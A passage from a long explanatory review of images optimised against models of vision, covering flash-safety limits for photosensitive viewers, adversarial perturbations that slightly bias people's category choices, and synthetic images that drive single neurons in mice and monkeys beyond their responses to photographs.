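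Limiting flashes to a quarter of the screen protects fewer people when the screen is close to the eye, because a quarter of a computer monitor fills much more of the visual field than a quarter of a television across the room. For a 19-inch monitor at typical viewing distances, Jordan and Vanderheiden estimate that the quarter-of-the-screen rule would leave about 57% of people who are sensitive to full-screen flashing at risk from the brightest and most provocative flashes, compared with about 16% under the WCAG rule. They recommend the WCAG rule for virtual reality, where a quarter of the view is even larger.

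There is little evidence that headsets cause harm. One study found that a headset can evoke the photoparoxysmal response about as well as a clinic's lamp. But Jordan and Vanderheiden found no published case of virtual reality provoking a photosensitive seizure, and Fisher and colleagues judge headsets harmless so far unless the content itself flashes or has other risky features. Cases may be rare because the devices are safe, or because few photosensitive children have worn one.

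Cinemas have the opposite problem, because white on a cinema screen measures only about 48 cd/m² but looks bright to viewers whose eyes have adapted to the dark. Scaling the limit of 20 cd/m² down in proportion would give 4.8 cd/m², and nobody knows whether that would protect an audience equally well. Some recent films have caused seizures, and studios have responded by issuing warnings or re-editing scenes.

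None of the screen rules apply to **consumer lights**. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two unrelated girls who, at age nine, had seizures after looking at the same model of novelty pen, which has a flashing red light. One had already had a seizure on a fairground ride, and when doctors showed her the pen during an EEG, an abnormal response appeared within seconds. The pen caused the other girl's only seizure. Both took valproate and had no more seizures during follow-up. The pen's leaflet contained a warning, but Gasparini and colleagues call such warnings vague and hard to find, and ask for international rules on flashing LEDs in products for children.

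**AI-generated video** falls under the same limits as any other footage, because the limits depend on what appears on the screen, not how it was made. An analyser can check a finished clip from a video generator just as it checks a film. Video generated while the viewer watches is harder to check, because the program would have to test each frame as it produces it. Games already pose this problem, since their images don't exist until someone plays. No published study seems to have measured how often video generators produce flashing that breaks the limits, so there is no basis yet for saying whether they break them more often than human editors do.

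### Using a predictive model to make images safer

Barbu, Banda and Katz used machine learning to reduce flashing in hazardous videos. They added flashes to ordinary videos and trained a network to remove them. The network reduced some flashing in real footage, but untrained observers judged the results, and the team did not check them against any guideline. Flikcer also uses machine learning, along with the ITU and Ofcom rules, and can delete frames to produce a safer copy. A simpler tool, an open-source filter for the video program FFmpeg, smooths out flashing as the video plays. Its developer consulted people with photosensitive epilepsy but did not follow a particular standard.

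All of these work from the properties of the video. No published study appears to have used a model of the brain's response to make an image less likely to provoke a seizure, but the necessary parts exist. The 2019 gamma model is simple enough for a computer to calculate which small changes to a picture would lower its predicted response, within a perturbation budget that keeps the picture recognisable. Doctors could then adapt the clinical method for testing drugs by showing photosensitive volunteers the original and altered pictures under EEG supervision and comparing how often each evokes abnormal activity.

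Until someone does this, a lower predicted gamma response is weak evidence that a picture is safer. The model learned from 86 grey, motionless pictures, so its predictions would not cover the red and blue flashes of 1997. The existing limits on flash rate, brightness and area would have stopped that sequence without a model of the brain.

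## Adversarial images that bias people's choices (2018 to 2023)

In 2018, researchers began to report that adversarial perturbations computed on neural networks can also change which category people choose for a photograph. This effect is much milder than a seizure but might affect anyone.

These experiments rely on adversarial effects transferring to people from networks trained to name objects, because the researchers do not fit a model to anyone's brain. They use the networks' classifications as the predicted response and record which button each person presses.

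### Ten networks behind a simulated retina

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reported the first thorough test of whether adversarial images bias people's choices. The team included Ian Goodfellow, who had earlier helped explain why small changes to an input can have large effects on a network.

Other researchers had found that a perturbation optimised against five networks at once is more likely to mislead a sixth. Elsayed and colleagues hoped that a human observer might behave like one more network, so they optimised each picture against ten networks together. For a target class $t$, such as "dog", they minimised

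$$J(x)=-\log P_{\text{ens}}(t\mid x),\qquad P_{\text{ens}}(t\mid x)\propto\Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{10}P_k(t\mid x)\Bigr)^{1/10}$$

where $P_k(t\mid x)$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to the target. The combined score multiplies the ten probabilities, so a single network that gives the target almost no chance pulls the whole score down. The search lowered $J$ in gradient steps of 2 per pixel value, within a budget of 32 (out of 255). The team kept only perturbations that misled all ten networks. A budget of 32 is large enough for people to notice the pattern on a screen.

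Human vision is sharp only in about the central five degrees, so a person looking at the middle of a picture would miss fine detail at its edge that a network can pick up. To keep the search from using such detail, the team also put a simulated retina in front of the networks, which blurred each part of the picture according to its distance from the centre. The team set the amount of blur using measurements of macaque vision and the size and distance of the screen.

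### What the observers did

Each of the 38 observers sat 61 centimetres from a screen and looked at a cross in the middle. A photograph about 15 centimetres wide replaced the cross for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast noise patterns followed, each lasting 20 milliseconds, to mask the picture. The observer then had to choose between two categories by pressing one of two buttons, a design called a forced choice. Each session used one pair: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

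People who can look at an image for as long as they like rarely mistake a cat for a dog, so a small effect would be hard to detect. The brief exposure caused errors even on clean photographs and left less time for feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones. The ten networks had no feedback connections, so people who saw an image only briefly should resemble them more closely.

Observers also saw two other kinds of picture besides the clean and adversarial photographs. For one, the team flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped pattern has the same strength and texture as the original but no longer lines up with the contents of the picture. If the perturbation caused errors only by lowering image quality, the flipped version would cause just as many, so a general loss of quality can't explain a difference between the two.

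For the other kind, neither answer was correct. The observer might see an aeroplane with a perturbation optimised towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40. Degrading a picture of an aeroplane gives observers no reason to prefer one wrong answer to the other, so a preference for the target class would mean that the pattern carries information about that class. This condition could not show whether the pattern also influences choices when the picture contains a real cat or dog, so the experiment needed both controls.

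### Results for the three image groups

When neither answer was correct, observers chose the target class more than half the time in all three groups. When the correct answer was available, they made more mistakes on adversarial pictures than on clean pictures or pictures with a flipped pattern.

| Group | Observers | Less accurate than on clean photographs | Less accurate than with the flipped pattern | Adversarial against flipped, all trials | Bias when neither answer was correct |
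|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | p < 0.001 | Middle |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | p = 0.05 | Strongest |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | p < 0.001 | Weakest |

Spiders and snakes gave the strongest bias when neither answer was correct, but the weakest statistical evidence that the adversarial pattern differed in effect from the flipped one, perhaps because fewer people saw them. Counting the observers who did worse with each pattern also gives weaker evidence than the p-values suggest. If the two patterns had the same effect, about half the observers would do worse on each, and by this rough measure only the result for vegetables is hard to attribute to chance.

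The full data are more convincing. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed them in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found that the average error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial pattern than with the flipped one. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that accuracy dropped by roughly 10% compared with clean photographs.

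Networks were far more vulnerable than people. The adversarial pictures fooled two networks not used in the optimisation 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the group, even though one of them had undergone adversarial training. The flipped patterns fooled these networks at most 1.5% of the time.

Elsayed and colleagues informally examined how the perturbations changed the photographs. Some broke up the edges of objects, while others strengthened edges or added texture. Many altered dark areas, where the eye notices small changes in brightness more easily. The team did not test which of these changes influenced people.

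### Can people guess the network's label?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that other researchers had made to mislead networks, and asked them to "think like a machine" and guess the network's label. If networks classify these images in a way that is alien to humans, people should do no better than chance.

Their first experiments used 48 abstract "fooling" images that the neural network AlexNet had confidently classified as everyday objects. When people chose between AlexNet's label and a random alternative, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. They still tended to pick it when the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a golden blob. They also chose AlexNet's label more often than chance when shown all 48 labels and asked "What is this?" Other experiments used coloured static, altered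 digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading textures.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the percentage of people who did better than chance, which was above 80% in every experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure hides how often people and networks disagree. They calculated the average agreement from the same data.

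| Experiment | People above chance (Zhou and Firestone) | Average agreement (Dujmović and colleagues) | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the network's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
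| Coloured static, eight options | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Rendered objects with misleading textures | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures can differ widely, as the experiments with 48 labels show. Someone guessing at random on 48 images would get one match on average, so two matches counted as better than chance. Zhou and Firestone's method also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. The actual figure was 88%, well above that, so the agreement was not due to chance. But none of the 335 people in the two experiments matched the network on half of the images or more.

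A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), had already applied a stricter test to the first experiment, counting a person as above chance only if a 95% confidence interval for that person's score excluded chance. The share of people who passed fell from 98% to 81%, and the share of images from 94% to 85%. Most people and images still showed the agreement, but fewer than the original figures imply.

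### Agreement with harder alternatives and other images

Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 people. They suspected that people were using superficial clues. One fooling image shows a glowing orange curve, which the network labels "volcano". That label is easy to choose over three random ones, but much harder to choose over "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also involve a glowing curve. Over ten images, people's agreement with the network was 50% with random alternatives and 28.5% with plausible ones; guessing would give 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 ImageNet categories available.

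The choice of image mattered just as much. For each category, the team had five fooling images that the network classified with equal confidence. People did far better than chance with the image that others had judged most like the category, and worse than chance with the one judged least like it.

The team then made new images by starting with random pixels and following the gradient until a network was more than 99% confident. When people were asked which of three such images contained a given object, they performed at chance, and no single image did reliably better. Zhou and Firestone had found above-chance agreement for coloured static, but their images came from an evolutionary search, and they noticed a small object-like patch in the middle of many of them. Whether people agree with a network therefore depends a good deal on how the image was made.

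In the last experiment, people saw 20 images that at least nine of ten networks classified in the same way. Agreement with the networks was again well above chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly below chance when they were plausible. The team had chosen the plausible labels using names that other volunteers suggested for the same images, so people were bound to find them attractive. The below-chance result therefore shows only that people had better descriptions available than the network's label, which may still have meant something to them.

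Both sides can therefore be right about their own data. People can often see why a network might give an image a certain label, but they would seldom choose that label themselves. Zhou and Firestone similarly pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A network limited to a fixed list of labels can't show this distinction in its output.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested newer networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four adversarially trained networks, two at a time, and searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that one network confidently classified as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network predicted individual choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while other people's majority choice predicted them 85% to 87% of the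 time.

Part of that result follows from the design. For every picture, exactly one of the two networks matches the person's choice, so the average over the four networks has to be 50%. It is more informative that none of the four did noticeably better than the others, even though people largely agreed with one another. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that they had not used to make the pictures. These matched people's choices 67% of the time on average, so they evidently have something in common with human observers, but this was well below the 81% agreement between people.

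None of these experiments repeated the 2018 test. Most asked people to name patterns that depict nothing, or images with changes that anyone could see. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in a famous panda picture, which a network labels a gibbon after a faint perturbation. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that Elsayed and colleagues had found a real effect, though it was small compared with the confident errors of networks.

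### The role of viewing time

Elsayed and colleagues had found their effect with exposures of 63 or 71 milliseconds, and it was unclear whether the effect depended on such brief viewing. In slides for a talk in September 2018, they wrote that the transfer "mostly vanishes" when people look for longer. Their example was a single striking image, a photograph of a spider perturbed towards "snake", shown to very few people. Of six who saw it briefly, 67% called it a snake, while none of 13 did in an email survey with no time limit.

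They suggested two explanations. Feedback within the visual system might correct the error if it has time to act. Or people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable, but to pictures that a search on networks without feedback would not find. A referee for NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, suggested measuring performance at shorter and longer time limits, which could have shown whether the effect fades gradually as feedback has more time to act.

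The closest test of whether the effect persists without a time limit is a control experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, a group that included all seven researchers from the 2018 paper. About 50 people sorted cats from dogs with unlimited time. They made errors on 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of those with a flipped pattern. The 4.6-point gap is within the range of 4 to 9 points found with brief exposure, which suggests that the effect does not disappear when people have more time. The comparison is loose because these participants took part online and the earlier ones in a laboratory.

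Veerabadran and colleagues suggested a more mundane explanation for the gap, which was that at a budget of 32 the adversarial pattern might cover the parts of a photograph that distinguish a cat from a dog. A flipped pattern would cover other parts, so the 2018 control would not rule this out. Their main experiments therefore used smaller budgets as well as unlimited time.

### Comparing two versions of one picture

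People will call a clear photograph of a vase a vase, whatever faint pattern is added to it. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with different patterns added. Both versions look like the same vase, so the vase gives no reason to prefer either, and the difference between the patterns can affect which one a person chooses. The pictures stayed on screen until the person answered.

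The team made the patterns with six networks and limited the change in any pixel value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. Participants were at home with different screens, so the team rotated, resized and shifted each picture at random during the search, to favour patterns that would still work at other sizes and angles. The simulated retina was not essential. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected it was important, but they had explored this with only one picture of a cat.

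In one experiment, both pictures showed the same cat, with one pattern raising the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other lowering it. People had to choose the more cat-like picture. A second experiment used photographs of other things, with a pattern optimised towards "cat" on one copy and the mirror image of that pattern on the other. In the third, the two copies were perturbed towards different new classes, for example an omelette perturbed towards "cat" in one copy and "truck" in the other. People chose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like picture in others.

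| Comparison | People | Average shift from chance (95% confidence interval) | Main weakness of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| More against less of the true class | 389 | 3 to 5 points | One pattern might just sharpen the picture and the other blur it |
| New class against mirrored pattern | 396 | 5 to 7 points | People might choose the more distorted picture |
| One new class against another | 389 | 5 to 7 points | The question seems to make no sense |

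In all three experiments, people's choices shifted in the direction the networks predicted, for each of the four classes or pairs of classes. The shift grew with the budget, and even at a budget of 2 it was too consistent to be due to chance.

The effect on people was also very small at that perturbation budget. In the experiment with two new classes, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the patterns. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that perturbations computed on robust networks have much larger effects on people.

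The networks predicted the direction of the average effect but were poor at predicting which pictures would influence people most. The team measured how strongly a separate network favoured the predicted picture in each pair and compared this with people's choices. The correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments.

### Why networks that rely on shape transferred better

Veerabadran and colleagues also asked whether the type of network matters. Convolutional networks, which the 2018 study used, pass small filters over a picture and build up larger features layer by layer. Self-attention networks cut the picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, however far apart. The team trained both types on the same data, to nearly identical accuracy.

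When each type of network was tested with separate pairs of pictures, people made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks, a difference that could be due to chance. The team then compared the networks directly by showing people two versions of the same photograph, one altered using each type of network. Both alterations were optimised towards the same class, at a budget of 16. People chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

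The likely explanation is that the self-attention networks depended somewhat more on shape than the convolutional ones, scoring 46.9% against 41.7% on a test that replaces the textures of photographs. People recognise objects mainly by their outlines, whereas networks tend to rely more on texture. To raise the score for "cat" in a network that uses outlines, a perturbation has to change outlines, which people are also sensitive to. A perturbation that exploits fine texture may strongly affect a network's output but have almost no effect on people.

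The patterns fit this account. Those from the self-attention networks contained more edges and tended to follow contours already in the photograph. People were also more likely to prefer the picture whose pattern had the stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16. The two types of network also differ in many ways besides their use of shape, and patterns with clear edges may simply be easier to see. The team ruled out differences in overall brightness and contrast, but an experiment that varied only a network's reliance on shape would be a better test.

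### Degraded image quality

The comparison of two new classes is the best evidence that people were not simply responding to damaged pictures. If the truck version of the omelette were more distorted, and people picked the more distorted picture 60% of the time whatever the question, they would make the predicted choice on 60% of the truck questions but only 40% of the cat questions. That averages 50%, the same as guessing. Picture quality alone therefore cannot produce a score reliably above 50%, which requires people's answers to change with the question.

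People found the adversarial pictures in the mirrored-pattern experiment more distorted than the mirrored ones, but the team ran a control experiment and found that this difference did not account for the choices. They also found no sign that people were more sensitive to conspicuous patterns, such as texture added to an empty sky, than to less visible ones.

Picture quality may explain some of the errors in 2018. At a budget of 32, a pattern that fits the photograph can hide a spider's legs when the flipped version doesn't. But picture quality would not explain why people who saw an aeroplane chose "dog" more often when the pattern was designed to favour that answer.

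### A changed true class

Elsayed and colleagues assumed that an adversarial picture keeps the class of the original photograph. If a perturbation instead turned a picture of a cat into a passable picture of a dog, people who answered "dog" would be right. The team checked the assumption by looking at the pictures without a time limit, and the original class was still obvious in most of them. They acknowledged that anyone who wanted to mislead people who had unlimited time would need a better standard of truth than human labels.

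This is also a practical problem in computer vision. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people pictures that had misled their most robust network, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 out of 255. They estimated that about 10% of the pictures no longer fitted their original label. The photographs were only 32 pixels on a side, so a few changed pixels can alter the outline of an animal. Perturbations made using a robust network, as these were, also tend to look more meaningful to people.

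This objection applies much less to the 2023 pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to name single adversarial pictures and found few errors even at a budget of 16. At a budget of 2, hardly anyone could mistake an omelette for a cat, so the shift they still found in people's choices between two omelettes can't come from pictures that have really become cats.

### Forced choice and weak signals

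In a forced-choice task, people shown two nearly identical pictures of an omelette and asked which is more like a cat must pick one. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. Averaging many of these choices can still reveal a preference that nobody would mention if asked to describe the picture.

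The effect is too small to detect in one person's choices, but it is easy to detect in the average of many people. Each person judged 96 pairs, or 24 at each budget if the team divided them evenly. Someone guessing would make the predicted choice 12 times out of 24 on average, and a rate of 52% would raise that to 12.5. Chance typically moves one person's score by about 10 percentage points, far more than the 2-point effect, but it moves the average of 390 people by only about half a point.

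A standard model of perception gives a rough idea of what such a shift would do outside the experiment. It treats each glance at a picture as giving a certain amount of evidence for "cat", plus random noise with a standard deviation of one unit. If one picture gives $d$ units more evidence than the other, people choose it with probability

$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. A rate of 52% corresponds to $d\approx0.07$, and 56% to $d\approx0.21$.

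The same signal that shifts a forced choice by several percentage points barely changes what people call the object. For example, a photograph of a vase might lie three units on the vase side of the border with "cat". Noise would then make a person call it a cat on about 0.13% of glances. Moving it 0.07 units towards "cat" would raise this to 0.17%, and moving it 0.21 units would raise it to 0.26%. The three units are invented, but the pattern would be similar for any clear photograph.

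The objection is correct about the size of the effect. A forced choice between matched pictures is designed to magnify a weak signal, and the percentages do not measure how often a perturbation would change someone's choice in ordinary viewing. But the rate would stay at 50% if the patterns carried no information that people could use.

It is harder to tell whether the patterns changed what people saw or only gave them a hint. The team told participants that it would compare their answers with a machine's, and at a budget of 16 some patterns are visible enough for a careful person to search for something cat-like. Such deliberate guessing is less plausible at a budget of 2. Both teams warned that similar methods might make a politician look more or less trustworthy, but they tested only object categories, so their results do not show whether a perturbation can influence that kind of judgement.

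## Images that drive single neurons beyond their natural range (2019 onwards)

People's choices show only indirectly how an optimised picture affects the brain. In 2019, three groups reported more direct tests, in which they made pictures to excite particular neurons in mice or monkeys and then recorded the neurons' responses. All three found pictures that drove many neurons harder than the photographs they had tried. But the groups used different methods and different photographs as the benchmark for a natural response.

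### A model fitted overnight in mouse V1

Walker and colleagues used five mice whose neurons contained a protein that glows brighter when the cell is active. Each mouse stood on a treadmill in front of a screen with its head fixed in place, while a microscope could record more than 2,000 V1 neurons at once through a window in the skull.

On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 greyscale photographs once and another 100 ten times, for half a second each. A neuron's response to the same photograph varies, which limits how well any model can predict it. The team used the repeats to measure this limit. Their network reached 78% of it. Training a mouse to keep its gaze still is impractical, so the network also accounted for eye position, along with pupil size and running speed.

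Overnight, the team fitted the network and ran gradient ascent for 150 neurons in each mouse to find each neuron's most exciting image, the one with the largest predicted response that the search could find. Searches from different random starts produced much the same image. Over the following days, the team used three-dimensional maps of the tissue to locate the same cells again and showed each image 20 times. Each image strongly excited its target neuron and few of the others.

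### Unexpected shapes in V1

In the standard account, a V1 neuron prefers an edge or a few stripes at a particular angle. This preference is modelled mathematically as a Gabor patch, a set of stripes that fades out towards its borders. Many of the most exciting images instead had sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes or irregular dots.

To test whether these shapes affected the neurons' responses, the team compared each most exciting image with four alternatives. The first came from a linear model, which was the same network without the nonlinear steps in its core. The second was the Gabor patch with the highest predicted response. For the third, the team cropped 5,000 new photographs to the size and position of the most exciting image, ran them through the network, and took the one with the highest predicted response. These three alternatives had the same average brightness and contrast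 as the most exciting image, because a neuron may respond more to higher contrast whatever the pattern. The fourth was the chosen photograph, uncropped.

| Alternative image | Neurons that responded more to the most exciting image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's best image | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
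| Same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The photographs were the strongest of the comparison images. Of the 150 neurons, 11 responded significantly more to a photograph than to their most exciting image. At the 5% threshold used, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction, so some of the 11 probably did prefer the photograph. The chosen photographs closely resembled the most exciting images, which suggests that the odd shapes in those images are common in natural scenes.

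The linear model's image still gave better predictions of a neuron's responses to photographs when the team used each image as a template and measured how well the photographs matched it. For a linear neuron, the best template is also the most exciting image. These neurons are nonlinear, so the two differ, and a search can find an image that excites a neuron more than its best template does.

In each mouse, the team selected 150 reliable and well-predicted neurons for which the full network outperformed the linear one by the largest margin. The results therefore show that such preferences exist, but are poor evidence of how common they are in V1. The comparisons with Gabor patches and photographs also come from a single mouse.

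### Raising one V4 site and holding others down

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo (2019) applied a similar idea to V4 in monkeys in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*. They started with a network already trained to name objects. They then matched the recorded neurons, five to 40 at a time, to the network's units, using the neurons' responses to a set of images.

The simpler of their two tasks, which they called stretching, was to drive one neuron as hard as possible. According to MIT's own account, carried by Neuroscience News as *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, the synthetic images raised activity on average about 40% above the response to natural images like those used to train the model. The synthetic images did not resemble natural objects.

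The harder task was to raise one neuron's activity while keeping its neighbours' activity low. Neighbouring V4 neurons often respond to the same part of the visual field, so a bolder pattern there could excite all of them. The image has to exploit differences in the patterns they prefer. For most of the neurons tested, the team raised the target's activity with little increase in the others. In their abstract, they describe the control as unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

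The model predicted responses to the synthetic images with about 54% accuracy, compared with nearly 90% for natural images, but this was enough to shift responses in the intended direction. Researchers have long disputed whether these networks explain vision, and DiCarlo argued that they are already useful for controlling neurons whether or not anyone understands how they work. Bashivan suggested that models of the neurons involved in emotion might one day help to treat disorders such as depression, though the V4 experiment did not test this. Later work studied IT and used much subtler changes to photographs.

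### Images evolved from live responses

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used XDream, the evolutionary search guided by a living neuron's firing, without any model of the neuron.

A monkey looked at a dot while pictures appeared for a tenth of a second each. The first generation was 40 random grey textures. After each generation, the program kept the ten pictures that had evoked the most spikes and bred 30 new ones. A session took one to three hours and ran for up to 250 generations, or about 7,500 different pictures.

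The team ran 46 such experiments on IT sites in six monkeys, and in 45 experiments responses to the evolving pictures rose significantly. The average rise ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. Familiar reference pictures shown throughout each session evoked roughly the same response at the end as at the start, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable.

Some of the images were recognisable. For one neuron that responded most strongly to photographs of monkeys' faces and bodies, the optimisation repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a pinkish region with small dark spots. For other neurons, it produced a single black dot on a tan background, or patterns with no obvious name.

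A search on a model can exploit the model's mistakes. A search on live responses avoids this problem, but a chance burst of spikes can make a mediocre picture seem effective. To check for this in the neuron that preferred monkeys, the team showed the best picture from each generation again two days later, 10 to 12 times, and the later generations still evoked larger responses. Live evolution also takes a whole session for one target, whereas Walker and colleagues could optimise images for 150 neurons in a single night. However, Ponce and colleagues report that evolved images can drive neurons more strongly than images optimised on network models of those neurons.

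Responses to the strongest pictures also depended more on how the pictures were shown. When the team moved, resized or rotated a set of pictures, the order of a neuron's responses changed more for evolved pictures than for natural ones. A very effective image may therefore lose more of its advantage when it falls on a different part of the eye.

The choice of generator also matters. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Ponce and Binxu Wang ran two searches side by side for the same site. One used the 2019 generator, which tends to make textures and fragments, and the other used a generator that makes realistic pictures of whole objects.

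| Area | Successful searches, texture generator | Successful searches, object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

An experimenter who used only the object generator might have concluded that optimising images does not increase V1 responses. In posterior IT, images from the two generators evoked similar firing rates. These images looked very different overall but tended to share local details. For one site, one search produced a plain brown curved surface, and the other produced a bird on grass with the same curved edge in its neck.

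### The natural images used for comparison

No experiment can show an animal every natural image, so a response "beyond the natural range" is one that exceeds the neuron's responses to the natural images the experimenters used. Each of the 2019 groups used a different set.

| | Walker and colleagues | Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo | Ponce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Mouse V1 | Monkey V4 | Monkey IT |
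| Score for the search | Predicted response | Predicted response | Measured response |
| Natural comparison | The photograph with the highest predicted response out of 5,000 | Natural images like those used to train the model | The strongest measured response to 108 or 2,550 reference pictures |
| Result | Optimised image stronger for 114 of 150 neurons, significantly so for 52 | About 40% more activity on average | Evolved image significantly stronger in 24 of 46 experiments, weaker in 1 |

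Walker and colleagues had a larger pool of photographs, but they tested each neuron only with the one their network ranked first, so they may have missed a better one if the ranking was wrong. Ponce and colleagues had fewer reference pictures but recorded the response to every one. In 21 of their 46 experiments, the strongest responses to evolved and natural images did not differ significantly.

Whether evolved images beat natural pictures depends heavily on which natural pictures are tested. In one of the few experiments where natural pictures did slightly better, the site responded best to photographs of a person who looked after the monkeys every day, wearing the institution's protective mask and gown. The response to these photographs exceeded the response to the evolved images by four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum. Few standard photograph collections would include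 that person, and without those photographs the evolved images would probably have done better.

A larger set is more likely to contain a strong natural image. If a share $p$ of natural images can drive a neuron to some high level, the chance that a random set of $N$ contains at least one of them is

$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, provide a value for $p$. They ran more than 41 million crops of natural images through models of mouse V1 neurons. On average, only 0.006% of the crops were predicted to excite a neuron at least 85% as strongly as its most exciting image. At that rate, the chance that a random set of pictures contains at least one such image is 0.6% for 108 pictures, 14% for 2,550 and 26% for 5,000. The full 41 million would contain about 2,500.

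These figures are only a rough guide to the monkey experiments. Ponce and colleagues filled their larger set with faces, bodies and animals, which suit many IT neurons far better than random crops would. Neurons vary widely, and for most of those that Ding and colleagues studied, the whole collection contained no more than 20 such crops. Still, a set of a few thousand photographs can easily miss a natural image that comes close to the optimised one.

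Ponce and colleagues could compare evolved images with far more photographs in artificial neurons, which don't tire. They evolved images for units in CaffeNet, an object-recognition network, and most of these images produced a stronger response than any of more than 1.4 million photographs. One unit responded about 1.4 times as strongly to its evolved image as to the best photograph. This makes it plausible that real neurons also have superstimuli, but extreme responses may be easier to produce in a network than in a brain.

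### Different images that excite the same neuron

A single most exciting image doesn't show everything a neuron responds to. In V1, neurons called simple cells need stripes in an exact position, while complex cells respond about as well if the stripes shift sideways. A search for one image could return the same stripes for both.

Ding and colleagues therefore searched for 20 images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible. Each image $x_i$ had to satisfy

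$$\hat r(x_i)\ \ge\ 0.85\,\hat r(x^{*})$$

where $x^{*}$ is the most exciting image. The team then showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the measured response averaged 75% of the response to the most exciting image, somewhat below the predicted 85%. The images are thus nearly as effective as the best one, though not equally so.

Resemblance to the most exciting image does not alone explain why the 20 images worked. The team altered the most exciting image in random directions, keeping the results closer to the original than any of the 20 images were. These altered pictures evoked only 55% of the response to the 20 images. Activity across the mice's whole V1 population also differed enough between the 20 images for a simple classifier to identify which of two had been on screen, with a median accuracy of 80%.

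Many neurons fitted neither the simple nor the complex type. To excite these neurons strongly, an image had to contain a fixed pattern in one part but could contain any piece of a particular texture in the other. New images built this way evoked 86% of the response to the original 20 images, compared with 31% for images made entirely from pieces of texture.

The textured part usually contained finer detail than the fixed part, and Ding and colleagues suggest that these neurons help to detect the borders of objects, where the texture often changes. The model predicted that a neuron would respond more strongly to photographs of birds when the bird's outline lined up with the division between the two parts. The team tested the two-part structure in living mice, so it is better supported than the idea about borders, which rests on predicted responses.

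### Digital twins of visual cortex

Researchers now often call such an encoding model a digital twin, because it can stand in for the recorded neurons in experiments that would take too long in an animal. Each of the 2019 networks modelled one mouse. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes a much larger model of mouse visual cortex, trained on responses to natural video. It also predicted responses to still images and noise patterns, which it had not been trained on. Most of the network can be reused for a new mouse, so fitting the rest takes relatively little new data.

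One such twin models the mouse in the MICrONS dataset, which combines the responses of more than 75,000 neurons with an electron-microscope map of their connections. Making the map required slicing up the mouse's brain, so researchers can't test new images on the animal and can find its neurons' most exciting images only by searching with the twin.

Ding and colleagues first tested this approach on three living mice. They built similar twins from responses to video, used them to make sets of varied images and showed these to the mice. The images evoked 80% of the response to the most exciting image, close to the predicted 85%. The team then applied the method to MICrONS and found that neurons tended to tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that sent them signals did. This fits the old idea that the visual system builds tolerance in stages, here within one layer of V1.

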